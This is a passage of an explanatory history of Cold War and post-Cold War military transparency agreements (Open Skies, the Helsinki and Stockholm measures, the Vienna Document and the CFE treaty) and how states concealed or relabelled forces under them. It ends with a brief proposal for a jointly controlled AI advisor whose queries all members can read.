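# Military transparency agreements and secret advantage: Open Skies, the Vienna Document and visible queries to a shared AI advisor

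## Military transparency agreements and the problem of secret advantage

Under military transparency agreements, states show one another what their armed forces are doing. They may exchange figures on troops and equipment, announce exercises in advance, invite foreign observers, admit inspectors or let a rival's aircraft photograph their territory. Most of these practices developed in Europe during the Cold War, between the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. They were meant to make war less likely to start by surprise or because one side misread the other. An agreed rule that makes military activity more visible or predictable without limiting forces is usually called a confidence-building measure. European documents since 1986 say "confidence- and security-building measure", and some writers stretch the term to cover economic and cultural contacts as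 well (Stimson Center 1998). The narrower military sense matters here because it raises a factual question: did states that had agreed to be seen stop seeking military advantage in secret?

### Why states hide military preparations

A state that arms improves its chances in a war and its bargaining position in peacetime, because rivals concede more to an opponent they expect to lose to. A rival that notices in time can build up its own forces, impose sanctions or attack before the new weapons are ready. Secrecy helps the arming state keep its gain by delaying these responses, ideally until they come too late. Secret advantage-seeking means building, moving or preparing forces in a way meant to stay hidden from rivals until it gives an advantage, whether in a three-week mobilisation or a ten-year weapons programme.

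China's entry into the Korean War is a good example of secret advantage. In late November 1950 the American-led United Nations command believed that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, facing more than 440,000 of its own troops. China had actually moved over 300,000 soldiers across the border. They had marched along indirect mountain roads and camouflaged every man, animal and piece of equipment by day. Any unit that had to move in daylight was under orders to freeze when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot a man who did not. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur launched what he expected to be the final offensive, and a mass Chinese counterattack defeated it.

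Hiding 300,000 soldiers was odd for a government that wanted the Americans to stay out of North Korea, since the sight of them might have persuaded the Americans to stop. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) explains this as a conflict between two aims. A strong state wants its opponent to know that it is strong during negotiations. But if talks fail and fighting starts, it would rather the opponent had thought it weak, because an opponent that expects an easy war does not pay for extra forces.

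His model turns this into a threshold. In a made-up example, extra mobilisation by the opponent would cut a weak enemy's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and a strong enemy's by 25, and is worthwhile only if the expected cut exceeds 10 points. The opponent will then mobilise further only if it puts the probability of facing a strong enemy above 25%. A strong state can therefore gain by making the modest demands of a weak one and hiding its preparations, even though it gives up some bargaining power.

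In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) argue that in long peacetime competitions, states are more willing to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. This implies that states most want to hide the capabilities a rival could counter.

The rival's worst case is a fait accompli, in which the other side seizes territory before anyone can react and then dares others to reverse it. This fear does damage even when nobody is planning an attack. A government that cannot see what its neighbour is building has reason to arm as a precaution, and the neighbour will notice and may arm in response. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arming is not inherently hard to observe, and that a state could in principle prove its restraint by giving the other side enough access to its territory. States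 seldom do, in part because access that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

### Limiting forces and revealing them

An agreement can limit how many tanks a state has, or it can only require the state to report the number. Under a limit, an inspector who counts one tank too many has found a violation. Under a reporting requirement, a state can double its tank force and still comply if it reports the new number, even if the increase alarms its rivals.

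The first European confidence-building measures, in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, were designed only to reveal information. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, stresses that they were meant to reduce secrecy, never to cut or control states' forces. The hope was that less secrecy would lead to fewer miscalculations and eventually a smaller chance of war. Transparency measures can also be used to verify that states comply with arms limits. The Security and Human Rights Monitor (2024) distinguishes measures that form part of "hard" arms control in this way from those that stand alone.

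Three instruments carried most of the European system:

- Under the Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, states exchange military data every year, give notice of larger exercises, invite observers to the largest and accept inspections.
- The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed the same year, set binding ceilings on tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment and provided for inspections to check them.
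- The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, allows its parties to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory at short notice.

The CFE treaty limits forces, while the Open Skies Treaty and the Vienna Document mainly reveal them. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), under which all three sit, credits the CFE treaty with the destruction of about 50,000 weapon systems in its early years. The other two did not require states to scrap any weapons, though the Vienna negotiators did agree a few caps on how often states could hold very large exercises. Such caps were hard to get. Darilek observes that European officials found it easier to reduce their forces than to accept restrictions on what they could do with them.

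Ceilings do not remove the temptation to cheat, either. All the parties to the naval agreements of the 1920s and 1930s sought an advantage within the permitted numbers, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts that Germany and Japan also sought one by breaking their commitments.

### How being seen might deter

If a visibility rule forbids so little, why would it restrain anyone? There are three plausible mechanisms, and they act on different people.

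The most familiar way transparency discourages states from seeking a secret advantage is by making cheating more likely to be caught. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook on verification from UNIDIR, a United Nations research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, argues that monitoring can deter even when it is far from perfect, because a violator can never be sure whether its activity will stay unnoticed, or for how long. Overlapping sources help, since a declaration, a satellite photograph and an inspector's notes may each look harmless but together expose a contradiction. However, the handbook acknowledges that monitoring can do little to stop a state that is willing to bear the consequences of being caught. This is a serious limit for agreements that only require disclosure, because the likely penalty for leaving something out of a report is an awkward meeting.

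Under a second mechanism, surprise loses its value to the military planner, whose position Darilek describes as a double bind. If the rules require states to give several weeks' notice of large exercises and admit inspectors on demand, a government preparing an attack gives its victim time whether it complies or refuses. Complying disrupts its preparations and risks their discovery, while refusing warns the victim.

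Cold War critics thought a determined attacker could prepare within the notice rules, get through several inspections without revealing its plans and then strike. Others replied that this was conceivable, but that no sensible planner would risk discovery by a random inspection. No European war tested either view before the Cold War ended, and both sides relied on judgement about how attackers think.

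Newer proposals rest on the same intuition. *Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, 2020) recommends keeping 92 long-endurance drones over the western Pacific and the edges of Europe, at about $1.4 billion a year. It assumes that China and Russia are less likely to try opportunistic aggression if they know they are under constant watch. This surveillance would not have their consent, and the proposal isn't evidence that it would deter them, because it assumes that effect.

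Transparency also lets a government with nothing to hide prove it to its neighbours. A neighbour that can check has less reason to assume the worst, and so less reason to start secret preparations of its own. Darilek thinks the act of sharing information may matter more than the details, because intelligence services would have picked up much of the information anyway.

A dishonest state can use the same channel to calm justified suspicion, and a rule that lets it do so is worse than no rule. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn of violators who take part in verification to claim a "clean bill of health", and critics of the Helsinki measures asked what would happen if a properly announced exercise, with foreign observers present, turned out to be the start of an attack.

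### What a visibility rule can change

After a state signs such an agreement, its rivals may see less to worry them for several reasons. The agreement may have reduced secret activity, with the state giving up hidden preparations it would otherwise have made. It may instead have caused displacement, where the state moves a hidden activity, or changes its form or size, so that the agreement does not cover it. Or the state may have carried on as before, and its rivals learned of its activity sooner. One agreement can have all three effects on different activities, but the differences matter to anyone deciding whether to copy it.

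The best evidence that a transparency rule reduced hidden activity is minutes, orders or testimony from inside the state showing that officials dropped or shrank a plan because they expected exposure. Without such records, the next best evidence is a fall in hidden activity everywhere, including areas the rule does not cover, that starts when the rule takes effect and reverses when it lapses. Even this pattern can mislead, because Darilek's history shows that transparency agreements tended to follow political thaws. A thaw may have led a state both to sign and to become less secretive.

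Displacement leaves a different pattern, with less activity where the rule applies and more just outside it. Analysts can look for exercises that bunch slightly below the size that requires notice, or for one large exercise declared as several small ones. They can also look at the kinds of force a rule leaves out. The Vienna Document mainly covers ground forces, and includes naval and air units only when they take part in operations such as landings and parachute assaults, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023). A government that wanted to prepare something unobserved could try to use the forces left out.

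Whether an agreement gave earlier warning depends mostly on when it first produced the information and when rivals would have had it from national technical means, meaning their own satellites and other sensors. It also matters whether anybody used the extra time. Warning is useful because it lets a defender call up reserves or evacuate a town, but if a state attacks as planned despite being observed, it has not been deterred.

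### Why a clean record proves little

It is tempting to skip all this and count violations. If decades of inspections turn up hardly any cheating, surely the system works?

Iraq is the standard reason for doubt. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) went twice a year to Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They saw the facilities Iraq had declared, which occupied little more than a quarter of the site. In November 1991 a British minister told Parliament that their reports had indicated no significant diversion of the nuclear material under safeguards (Hansard, 1991). By then it was public knowledge that Iraq had been seeking a bomb. Exposing the programme took a military defeat, a Security Council mandate and a flow of intelligence. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists what the new inspectors found, including a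 uranium enrichment effort using giant magnets, which Iraq had trucked from site to site to hide them from the inspectors; nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported; and weapons documents in two buildings in central Baghdad.

The earlier inspectors missed Iraq's programme because Iraq had built it where they had no right to look. The IAEA has since described checking declared sites without also looking for undeclared ones as a mistake of the whole community. In 1997 it adopted an Additional Protocol that gave inspectors more authority.

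A little arithmetic shows how weak the inference from a clean record can be. Say observers put the chance that a state is cheating at 30%, and their monitoring would catch a cheat one time in five. If a year passes and they find nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 26%. With monitoring that catches nine cheats in ten, the same empty report should bring it down to about 4%. Everything depends on the detection rate, and nobody can work that out from the cheats who got caught, because the ones who escaped are missing from the count. Amrom Katz, a former American arms control official, put it more neatly when he said of the Soviet Union that "we have never found anything that the Russians have successfully hidden", in a remark quoted by Moss (1979), in *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?*

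Katz's line proves nothing about what the Russians were hiding, and a suspicious enough reader could use it to dismiss any good record. The strongest evidence therefore comes from cases where a second source, such as satellite imagery, an opened archive or an invasion, later showed what a state had left out of its declarations.

### A shared AI advisor with visible queries

One proposal for advanced AI would apply a visibility rule to questions instead of troops. Several states would jointly control and consult a single advanced question-answering system, the shared advisor. Under the visible-query rule, each member could ask anything, but all the others could read the question and the answer. The rule is meant to address the worry that a state with private use of a powerful system could prepare an advantage its rivals would discover too late. Other schemes would monitor how states build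 AI systems. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines one in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above an agreed amount of computing power and accept monitoring of it. The visible-query rule would apply later, once the shared advisor is in use.

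## From Eisenhower's offer to compulsory inspections, 1955–1986

In July 1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva. On 21 July President Dwight Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let the other take as many aerial photographs as it wanted. The plan, soon known as Open Skies, limited no weapons. Eisenhower conceded that nobody had found an inspection method that could confirm the elimination of nuclear weapons, so he wanted to start with inspection and leave reductions for later. In the meantime the photographs would guard both countries against a great surprise attack.

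Eisenhower made the offer partly for effect. Before the speech, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles cabled Washington that the challenge might have "spectacular" appeal (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*). But American officials also took it seriously in private. A week after the speech, Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the plan as a propaganda stunt (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1955). He thought no state would start a nuclear war unless it felt certain of escaping retaliation, and that mutual reconnaissance could remove that certainty by making surprise impossible.

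### Why Moscow refused

The United States stood to learn much more than the Soviet Union. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1956) pointed out that anyone could already photograph 99% of American territory from a hired private plane, and said the Soviets had undoubtedly done so. American knowledge of the Soviet interior was patchy because Soviet defences shot down reconnaissance planes that flew far past the border, and camera balloons drifted with the wind.

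Nikita Khrushchev, the dominant Soviet leader, told Eisenhower at the buffet straight after the session that the proposal was impractical and mainly propaganda. He preferred a Soviet plan from that May, which would have stationed inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields to watch for armies moving forward. Eisenhower said he would accept the Soviet plan if Khrushchev accepted his. Khrushchev did not answer and, according to the American minutes, "ran out".

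The first public objections were mild. On 4 August Premier Nikolai Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet that both countries were so large that either could hide anything from the air. He added that the plan ignored forces stationed in other states, and the Americans responded later that month by including overseas bases. By the winter Soviet officials were objecting instead that the flights would supply the American air force with targets. Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, traces the rejection to a long-standing view of such flights as legitimised spying.

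The complaint about targets was more than an excuse. It was an early case of the transparency–security trade-off.

Khrushchev's son Sergei offers a further explanation for the refusal in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. He recalls that his father feared the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Western governments had taken the refusal as a sign that Moscow was hiding something dangerous. This is a son's recollection, written long afterwards, but later events fit it. In September 1961, once American satellites had begun to photograph the country, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, far fewer than earlier forecasts. Unlike China, which hid its strength in Korea in 1950 to win a battle, the Soviet Union seems to have hidden its weakness to avoid being attacked, so a state that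 refuses to be seen may have no secret advantage.

The argument continued at the United Nations into 1956. The Soviet Union wanted reductions first, including a ceiling of 1.5 million men on the American armed forces, which would have forced the United States to dismantle or severely weaken its network of overseas bases. The United States wanted aerial inspection first and shelved its earlier disarmament proposals, which annoyed Britain and France. In March 1956 the Soviet delegation conceded that states might consider aerial photography at an unspecified later stage. That summer the Americans stopped insisting that inspection come first and hinted that they would begin by photographing only a small part of the Soviet Union. By then, however, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko was calling the proposed flights "notorious".

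### Observation without consent

After failing to get Soviet permission for reconnaissance flights, the United States flew them anyway. On 4 July 1956 a U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters and missiles to reach, crossed into Soviet airspace. Moscow sent a protest note, though Khrushchev disliked complaining because it showed that he could not stop the flights. His engineers began work on new interceptors and missiles. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down the U-2 flying the twenty-fourth mission, and the quarrel that followed wrecked a summit in Paris.

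Satellites soon made the planes unnecessary. The American Discoverer entered service in 1960 and the Soviet Zenit followed, and both governments came to tolerate being photographed from orbit. American Heritage describes this as acceptance of Eisenhower's proposal without a formal agreement. A letter in Eisenhower's name, now among the CIA's declassified papers, welcomes the prospect of Soviet satellites observing American military activity and recalls his offer at Geneva. Neither government had chosen to become more open, but the nuclear agreements of 1972 later protected these satellites from interference.

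Early satellites passed overhead at predictable times and could not photograph through cloud, and even a perfect picture of a tank division could not show whether it was rehearsing or about to invade. Few governments owned satellites, so a Finnish or Yugoslav general who wanted to know what was happening across the border had to rely on a superpower or on what the neighbouring country chose to disclose.

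### Helsinki: notice without inspection

The rules on notifying neighbours of military exercises came out of a larger bargain. Since the 1950s the Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference to legitimise the borders drawn after the Second World War. According to *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025), President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in May 1972 that NATO would support the conference if Moscow joined talks on reducing forces in Central Europe. In August 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed the conference's final document, the Helsinki Final Act.

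The main military measure in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act required 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The notice had to give the exercise's purpose, area, dates and participating states, and the type and number of forces. States could also voluntarily invite observers and announce smaller exercises or large troop movements. In the Soviet Union, the rules applied only within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which excluded most of the country. The commitments were political and not legally binding.

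According to an American diplomatic cable published by Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, Moscow accepted the measures "however grudgingly" and then praised them. The day after Brezhnev's speech at Helsinki, the Soviet news agency TASS gave them nearly one of its four and a half pages on the Final Act.

Meanwhile American officials, whose side had spent twenty years asking for openness, were looking for ways around the rules they had just signed. Other declassified cables described by Unredacted show an attempt at displacement by relabelling with Reforger, the annual exercise in which American troops crossed the Atlantic to reinforce West Germany. Advisers at the State and Defense Departments thought they could avoid giving notice by calling Reforger a "military movement" instead of a manoeuvre, because the Final Act made notice of movements optional.

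Compliance over the next decade was patchy. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing for the OSCE, counts 72 large manoeuvres that states announced between 1975 and 1986. Foreign observers attended 47 of them, under tight restrictions. States also announced 53 smaller exercises, and observers attended 19. The figures do not show how many exercises states should have announced but did not.

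The Soviet exercise Zapad-81 tested the system during a crisis. In September 1981 about 100,000 troops exercised in the western Soviet Union and the Baltic, while the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule in neighbouring Poland. Moscow gave notice but left out details that the Final Act required, including the number of troops. Other governments could do little but protest, because they had no right to send inspectors to count the troops and the Final Act set no penalty for an incomplete notice.

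Zapad-81 is poor evidence of secret preparation, though. Soviet media publicised the exercise, and if Moscow meant to frighten the Poles, as many in the West believed, it needed them to know about it. A rule against secrecy does little about a threat made in public. Here the rule also failed to secure basic figures, which left neighbours unsure what the force was for. The Soviet army did not invade, and in December the Polish government imposed martial law itself. Nothing about the episode suggests that the notification rules influenced either decision.

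### Stockholm: inspections that states could not refuse

Martial law stalled the next round of talks, which had begun in Madrid in November 1980. The Reagan administration refused to negotiate as usual, and the meeting adjourned from March to November 1982. Graef credits neutral states with rescuing the talks by drafting a compromise that tied arms talks to stronger commitments on human rights. In 1983 all 35 governments, including Moscow, agreed to hold a conference in Stockholm on measures that would be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable. The measures would apply to all of Europe as far east as the Ural Mountains.

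Agreeing to verification in principle was easier than accepting inspectors. The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, and a week later NATO proposed a package that included on-site inspection. Delegates spent most of the next eighteen months arguing about whether to write concrete rules at all, because the Soviet side preferred general declarations. The deadlock lasted until late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspection, according to the history published with the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). Delegates needed a few days beyond the 19 September deadline, so they stopped the conference clock and finished on the 22nd.

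| | Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Stockholm Document (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Optional | Compulsory invitation at 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European frontiers | Everything west of the Urals |
| Annual calendar of exercises | None | Due by 15 November for the following year |
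| On-site inspection | None | Up to three a year, with no right of refusal |

Parachute drops and amphibious landings had lower thresholds, requiring notice at 3,000 troops and observers at 5,000. The new rules also closed the gap that had interested the Americans in the 1970s by requiring notice when 13,000 troops arrived in Europe, even if their government called it a movement.

Observers got more than a seat in a grandstand. Each state could send two, and the host had to give them maps, daily briefings and a chance to watch the main combat units and talk to commanders and troops. They still saw what the host had prepared for them. Inspections were meant for cases where another state doubted that the host was following the rules, and they worked as follows:

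- The inspecting state named an area where it believed a notifiable exercise was taking place, and gave its reasons. A dispute over the reasons could not delay the inspection.
- The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request.
- Up to four inspectors could then spend 48 hours in the area, on the ground, in the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars.
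- The inspecting state sent its report to every participating state.

No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Foreign inspectors could therefore spend at most six days a year checking on the western Soviet Union. With so little surveillance, any deterrent effect had to come from the difficulty of predicting where and when inspectors would arrive. A planner assembling an invasion force could now face the double bind that Darilek describes at 36 hours' notice.

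The negotiators also barred inspectors from defence installations, ships, military vehicles, aircraft and other sensitive points, but the host had to keep restricted areas small and could not use them to hide an exercise. These exclusions reduced collateral disclosure, which is what a visibility rule reveals beyond the facts needed to judge compliance. For example, an inspector could establish that two tank regiments were in a forest without learning how the tanks worked.

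A large gap remained for snap exercises, which begin without advance notice to the troops involved. A government had to announce one only as it started, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. No state could hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it had listed it in the previous year's calendar, and any above 75,000 had to be forecast about two years ahead. A state could therefore follow every rule and still send up to 40,000 soldiers into the field with no warning beyond an announcement as they set off. The thresholds also counted only troops exercising under a single command, which gave planners a reason to divide a large exercise into several smaller ones.

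### The first inspections

The rules took effect on 1 January 1987. That August American officers carried out the first inspection, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and a few more followed that year. In August 1988 four West German officers with cameras inspected Soviet and East German troops in the forests of East Germany, which would have been hard to imagine only a few years earlier.

Richter reports that the first observations in 1987 confirmed that states were following the rules, and that professional contact between officers helped to build trust. This record deserves more weight than the IAEA's in Iraq before 1991, because the Stockholm rules let the inspecting state choose the area to inspect. Divisions in the field are also hard to hide from satellites, so inspectors could compare what they were told with satellite images. But the inspectors were checking whether exercises matched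 their descriptions, so their findings gave no information about weapons under development or secret military plans.

In 1987, during separate talks on nuclear missiles, Moscow accepted in principle whatever verification an agreement needed. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1988), the Pentagon, which had long demanded comprehensive monitoring, then began to worry about what Soviet inspectors would see at American sites.

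### What changed the Soviet position

The order of events suggests that the Soviet Union accepted openness because of the new foreign policy of Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, rather than because it had learned from a decade of notices and observers that openness was safe. While the Helsinki rules were in force, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and sent out a defective notice for Zapad-81, and it resisted inspection until Gorbachev had been in office for more than a year. The Warsaw Pact announced a more defensive military doctrine in May 1987, three months before the first inspectors reached Minsk, so inspections cannot explain that shift. Richter concludes that states could strengthen the early measures only once a general understanding about détente was in place.

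Gorbachev's leadership only partly explains why Moscow accepted inspections. Moscow had agreed in 1983, before he took power, that the Stockholm measures would be verifiable and extend to the Urals. An American delegate told the Los Angeles Times (*Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*) that the Soviets also wanted a European disarmament conference and knew they would not get one without first reaching a deal on confidence-building.

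The inspections the Soviet Union accepted in 1986 were also far more limited than the proposal it had refused in 1955. Eisenhower had asked for photographs of the entire country when the Americans knew little about it and Soviet nuclear forces were weak. The Stockholm rules opened one exercise area at a time, for two days, and American satellites had already been photographing the country for 25 years. Even so, Moscow had never before given foreign powers an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

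Richter's account mentions no case of Soviet planners cancelling or shrinking an exercise because inspectors might come. The inspections are better evidence that transparency can help a government prove its policy has changed when its rivals have good reason to doubt it. George H. W. Bush asked for a bigger proof of the same kind when he revived Open Skies in 1989. Sokov notes that Bush called the proposal a test of whether the Soviet changes were genuine.

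## The Vienna Document and the conventional forces treaty, 1990–2011

Bush's revived Open Skies plan did not become a treaty until 1992, and two other agreements came first. On 17 November 1990 diplomats in Vienna adopted the first Vienna Document, which absorbed the Stockholm rules and added a yearly exchange of military data. Two days later, in Paris, 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE treaty, which put ceilings on their heavy weapons. The CFE treaty was legally binding but covered only the two alliances, while the Vienna Document was a political commitment that covered every state in the Helsinki process, including the neutral ones.

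### A year under the Vienna Document

Governments reissued the document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The latest edition, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, centres on an annual exchange of military information. By 15 December each state sends all the others a list of its land and air units, down to the brigade or regiment (usually a few thousand soldiers) and, in air forces, the wing. Each entry gives the unit's name, the headquarters above it, its peacetime location, its authorised manpower and its major weapons by type. A Swedish officer could look up how many tanks a Russian regiment was supposed to have and find its barracks on a map. States must also report plans to add large numbers of troops to a unit for more than 21 days.

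The lists leave out warships and stocks of ammunition, and they cover only forces in an agreed zone, which includes Europe as far as the Urals and, since 1992, former Soviet Central Asia. Russia therefore never had to list its units in Siberia, and the United States lists only the forces it keeps in Europe.

Within three months of approving a military budget, each government also reports its defence policy, planned changes to its forces and intended spending. These reports look years ahead, so they are the part of the document most relevant to a slow weapons programme. They are also the hardest part to enforce, because other states can send written questions about a budget but no inspectors visit to check the answers.

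For exercises, the document keeps Stockholm's yearly calendar and 42 days' notice but lowers most of the thresholds. Reaching any one of the figures below triggers the duty.

| | State must give notice | State must invite observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Heavy artillery, mortars and rocket launchers | 250 | 250 |
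| Troops in an amphibious, helicopter or parachute landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The document also limits how often states may hold large exercises. A state may hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops in any three years, and only six a year of more than 13,000. Snap exercises keep the exemption they had under the Stockholm rules.

Suppose a general wants to train 20,000 troops in one region in September. If they all answer to one headquarters for the exercise, his government must list it in the calendar, announce it by the summer and invite every other state to send observers. If he instead splits them into three exercises of about 6,700, each with its own commander, and none reaches the separate thresholds for weapons, his government doesn't have to notify other states or invite observers, even if all three take place in the same week on adjoining training grounds.

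The loophole comes from the single-command wording, which also dates from Stockholm. This wording spares a large country from having to add together unrelated training hundreds of kilometres apart, but it makes the whole obligation depend on something outsiders can hardly check. Satellite photographs would show tanks in all three places but not who was giving the orders, and an inspector who asked would have to take the commander's word. In 2012 the participating states encouraged one another to announce their most significant exercises below the thresholds, according to the Arms Control Association, but such notices were voluntary.

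Inspections of exercise areas work much as they did under the Stockholm rules. After three inspections in a calendar year, the host can refuse any more until January. An uneventful visit in February may therefore use up an inspection that a worried neighbour would want in September.

Foreign officers check the annual lists through evaluation visits, in which they go to a unit's base and compare what they find with what its government reported. A state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it has listed, up to a maximum of 15, and it gets at least five days' warning. It may decline because a unit is unavailable, up to five times a year and for no more than 30 days in total. It may also refuse a visit because of circumstances beyond its control (force majeure).

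A state that listed 600 units would accept ten evaluation visits a year, so visitors would need sixty years to see every unit, even if they never went to the same place twice. If the state had lied about 60 of the units, ten visits to randomly chosen units would have roughly a 65% chance of reaching at least one false entry. If it had lied about six, the chance would be about 10%, and the visitors would still have to notice the deception. Evaluation visits were therefore a fair check on widespread deception, but they were unlikely to expose a handful of units that a government particularly wanted to hide. Visitors with good satellite photographs could do better than choosing units at random.

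Under the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activities, a state worried by unscheduled troop movements can demand an explanation, and the other government must reply within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the worried state can request a meeting with that government, to be held within another 48 hours. Either of them can then request a meeting of all participating states, to be held within 48 hours more. If every step takes its full time, the general meeting opens six days after the first question. It can recommend measures but cannot impose them, because the OSCE decides by consensus and the state under suspicion takes part. In practice, the worried state gets an official answer, which may embarrass the other government later if it was false.

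### How the CFE treaty joined disclosure to limits

The CFE treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The limits were meant to remove the capability for surprise attack.

The Warsaw Pact states had far more weapons than NATO, so the treaty's equal ceilings required them to make larger cuts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, a chapter in a history of the treaty's inspections, the eastern states had to eliminate 34,665 weapons and NATO had to eliminate 12,914. Most of NATO's share had belonged to the East German army until Germany reunified. Both sides had 40 months to make the cuts after the treaty entered into force in 1992.

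Each state declared its weapons by unit and site, which gave inspectors something to check. They could visit the declared units and watch workers destroy the surplus, and the host could not refuse. They could also ask to search other areas, but the host could turn down those requests. During the reduction years a state had to accept inspections each year equal to 10% of its declared "objects of verification", meaning the units and depots that held treaty weapons. The figure later rose to 15%. A unit could expect CFE inspectors about once in ten years, and later once in seven, compared with once in sixty under the Vienna Document.

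Ceilings also gave governments a stronger reason to cheat. A state with 300 more tanks than its neighbours expected could list them in the Vienna exchange and put up with the complaints. If those tanks put it over its CFE limit, it had to destroy them, hide them or move them somewhere they did not count. The negotiators foresaw the last option. According to a US Senate report published by the Federation of American Scientists, a party could withdraw on 150 days' notice if another built up treaty-type weapons outside the treaty's scope on a scale that plainly threatened the balance in Europe.

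### Weapons beyond the Urals

The Soviet Union had started moving weapons out of the treaty area before there was a treaty to sign. In July 1988 it had about 142,000 tanks, artillery pieces and armoured combat vehicles west of the Urals. By the eve of signature it declared about 64,000. The Federation of American Scientists history gives the figures by type:

| Soviet weapons west of the Urals | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 | Fall since 1988 |
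|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 50% |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 67% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 49% |

Some of this equipment no longer existed or had left the country. Soviet diplomats said that their army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989. But Soviet forces had also moved more than 57,000 weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty set no limits and allowed no inspections. American officials had told senators to expect the treaty to make the Soviets destroy about 100,000 weapons, but the move meant they would have to destroy far fewer.

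The transfer was hardly a secret. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990. On 13 October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze sent the American secretary of state, James Baker, a letter with detailed figures. Before the treaty was signed, *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, put the number of tanks moved at 15,000 or more.

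The official data still came as a shock. On 18 November, the day before the signing, delegates set out their national data books on tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace and collected copies of each other's. An American negotiator who was there told historians from the Federation of American Scientists that it had the "aura of a bazaar". Within days officials had compared the Soviet book with the figures Moscow gave in 1988 and reported to President Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 weapons were unaccounted for.

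This alarm turned out to be mostly false. Shevardnadze had already explained in his letter where the equipment went, and in January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the gap to between 2,000 and 3,000 weapons. Disclosure helped somewhat, because without the letter and the data books the two governments would have had much less to compare. The episode also shows how easily unexpected figures released suddenly can look like deception, even to officials who already have the explanation.

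A smaller group of weapons caused more trouble. The Soviet data books showed that Moscow had reassigned three motorised infantry divisions to the naval infantry and given heavy weapons to a new coastal defence force. Together these forces held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces within the treaty area. Soviet diplomats argued that none of these weapons counted because the treaty did not cover naval forces. They made a similar case for about 1,700 armoured vehicles with the missile forces. A US government commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, puts the uncounted total at over 6,000 weapons.

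In the 1970s American officials had considered relabelling Reforger a "movement" in the same way. In 1990 the relabelling would also have reduced inspections. In October a Soviet negotiator had told other delegates to expect about 1,600 inspectable units and depots, but Moscow declared fewer than 1,000. With a quota of 10%, that meant fewer than 100 inspections a year instead of about 160. The weapons moved east accounted for much of this drop, because the units that had lost them no longer had anything to inspect.

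In December the American negotiator, James Woolsey, flew to Moscow to object. Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov refused to change anything, and Woolsey told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". On 14 February 1991 Moscow resubmitted its data, still excluding the disputed units, and Baker announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. The deadlock lasted until late May, when Mikhail Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington with orders not to come home without a solution, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*.

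The settlement of June 1991 dealt separately with the relabelled weapons and those beyond the Urals:

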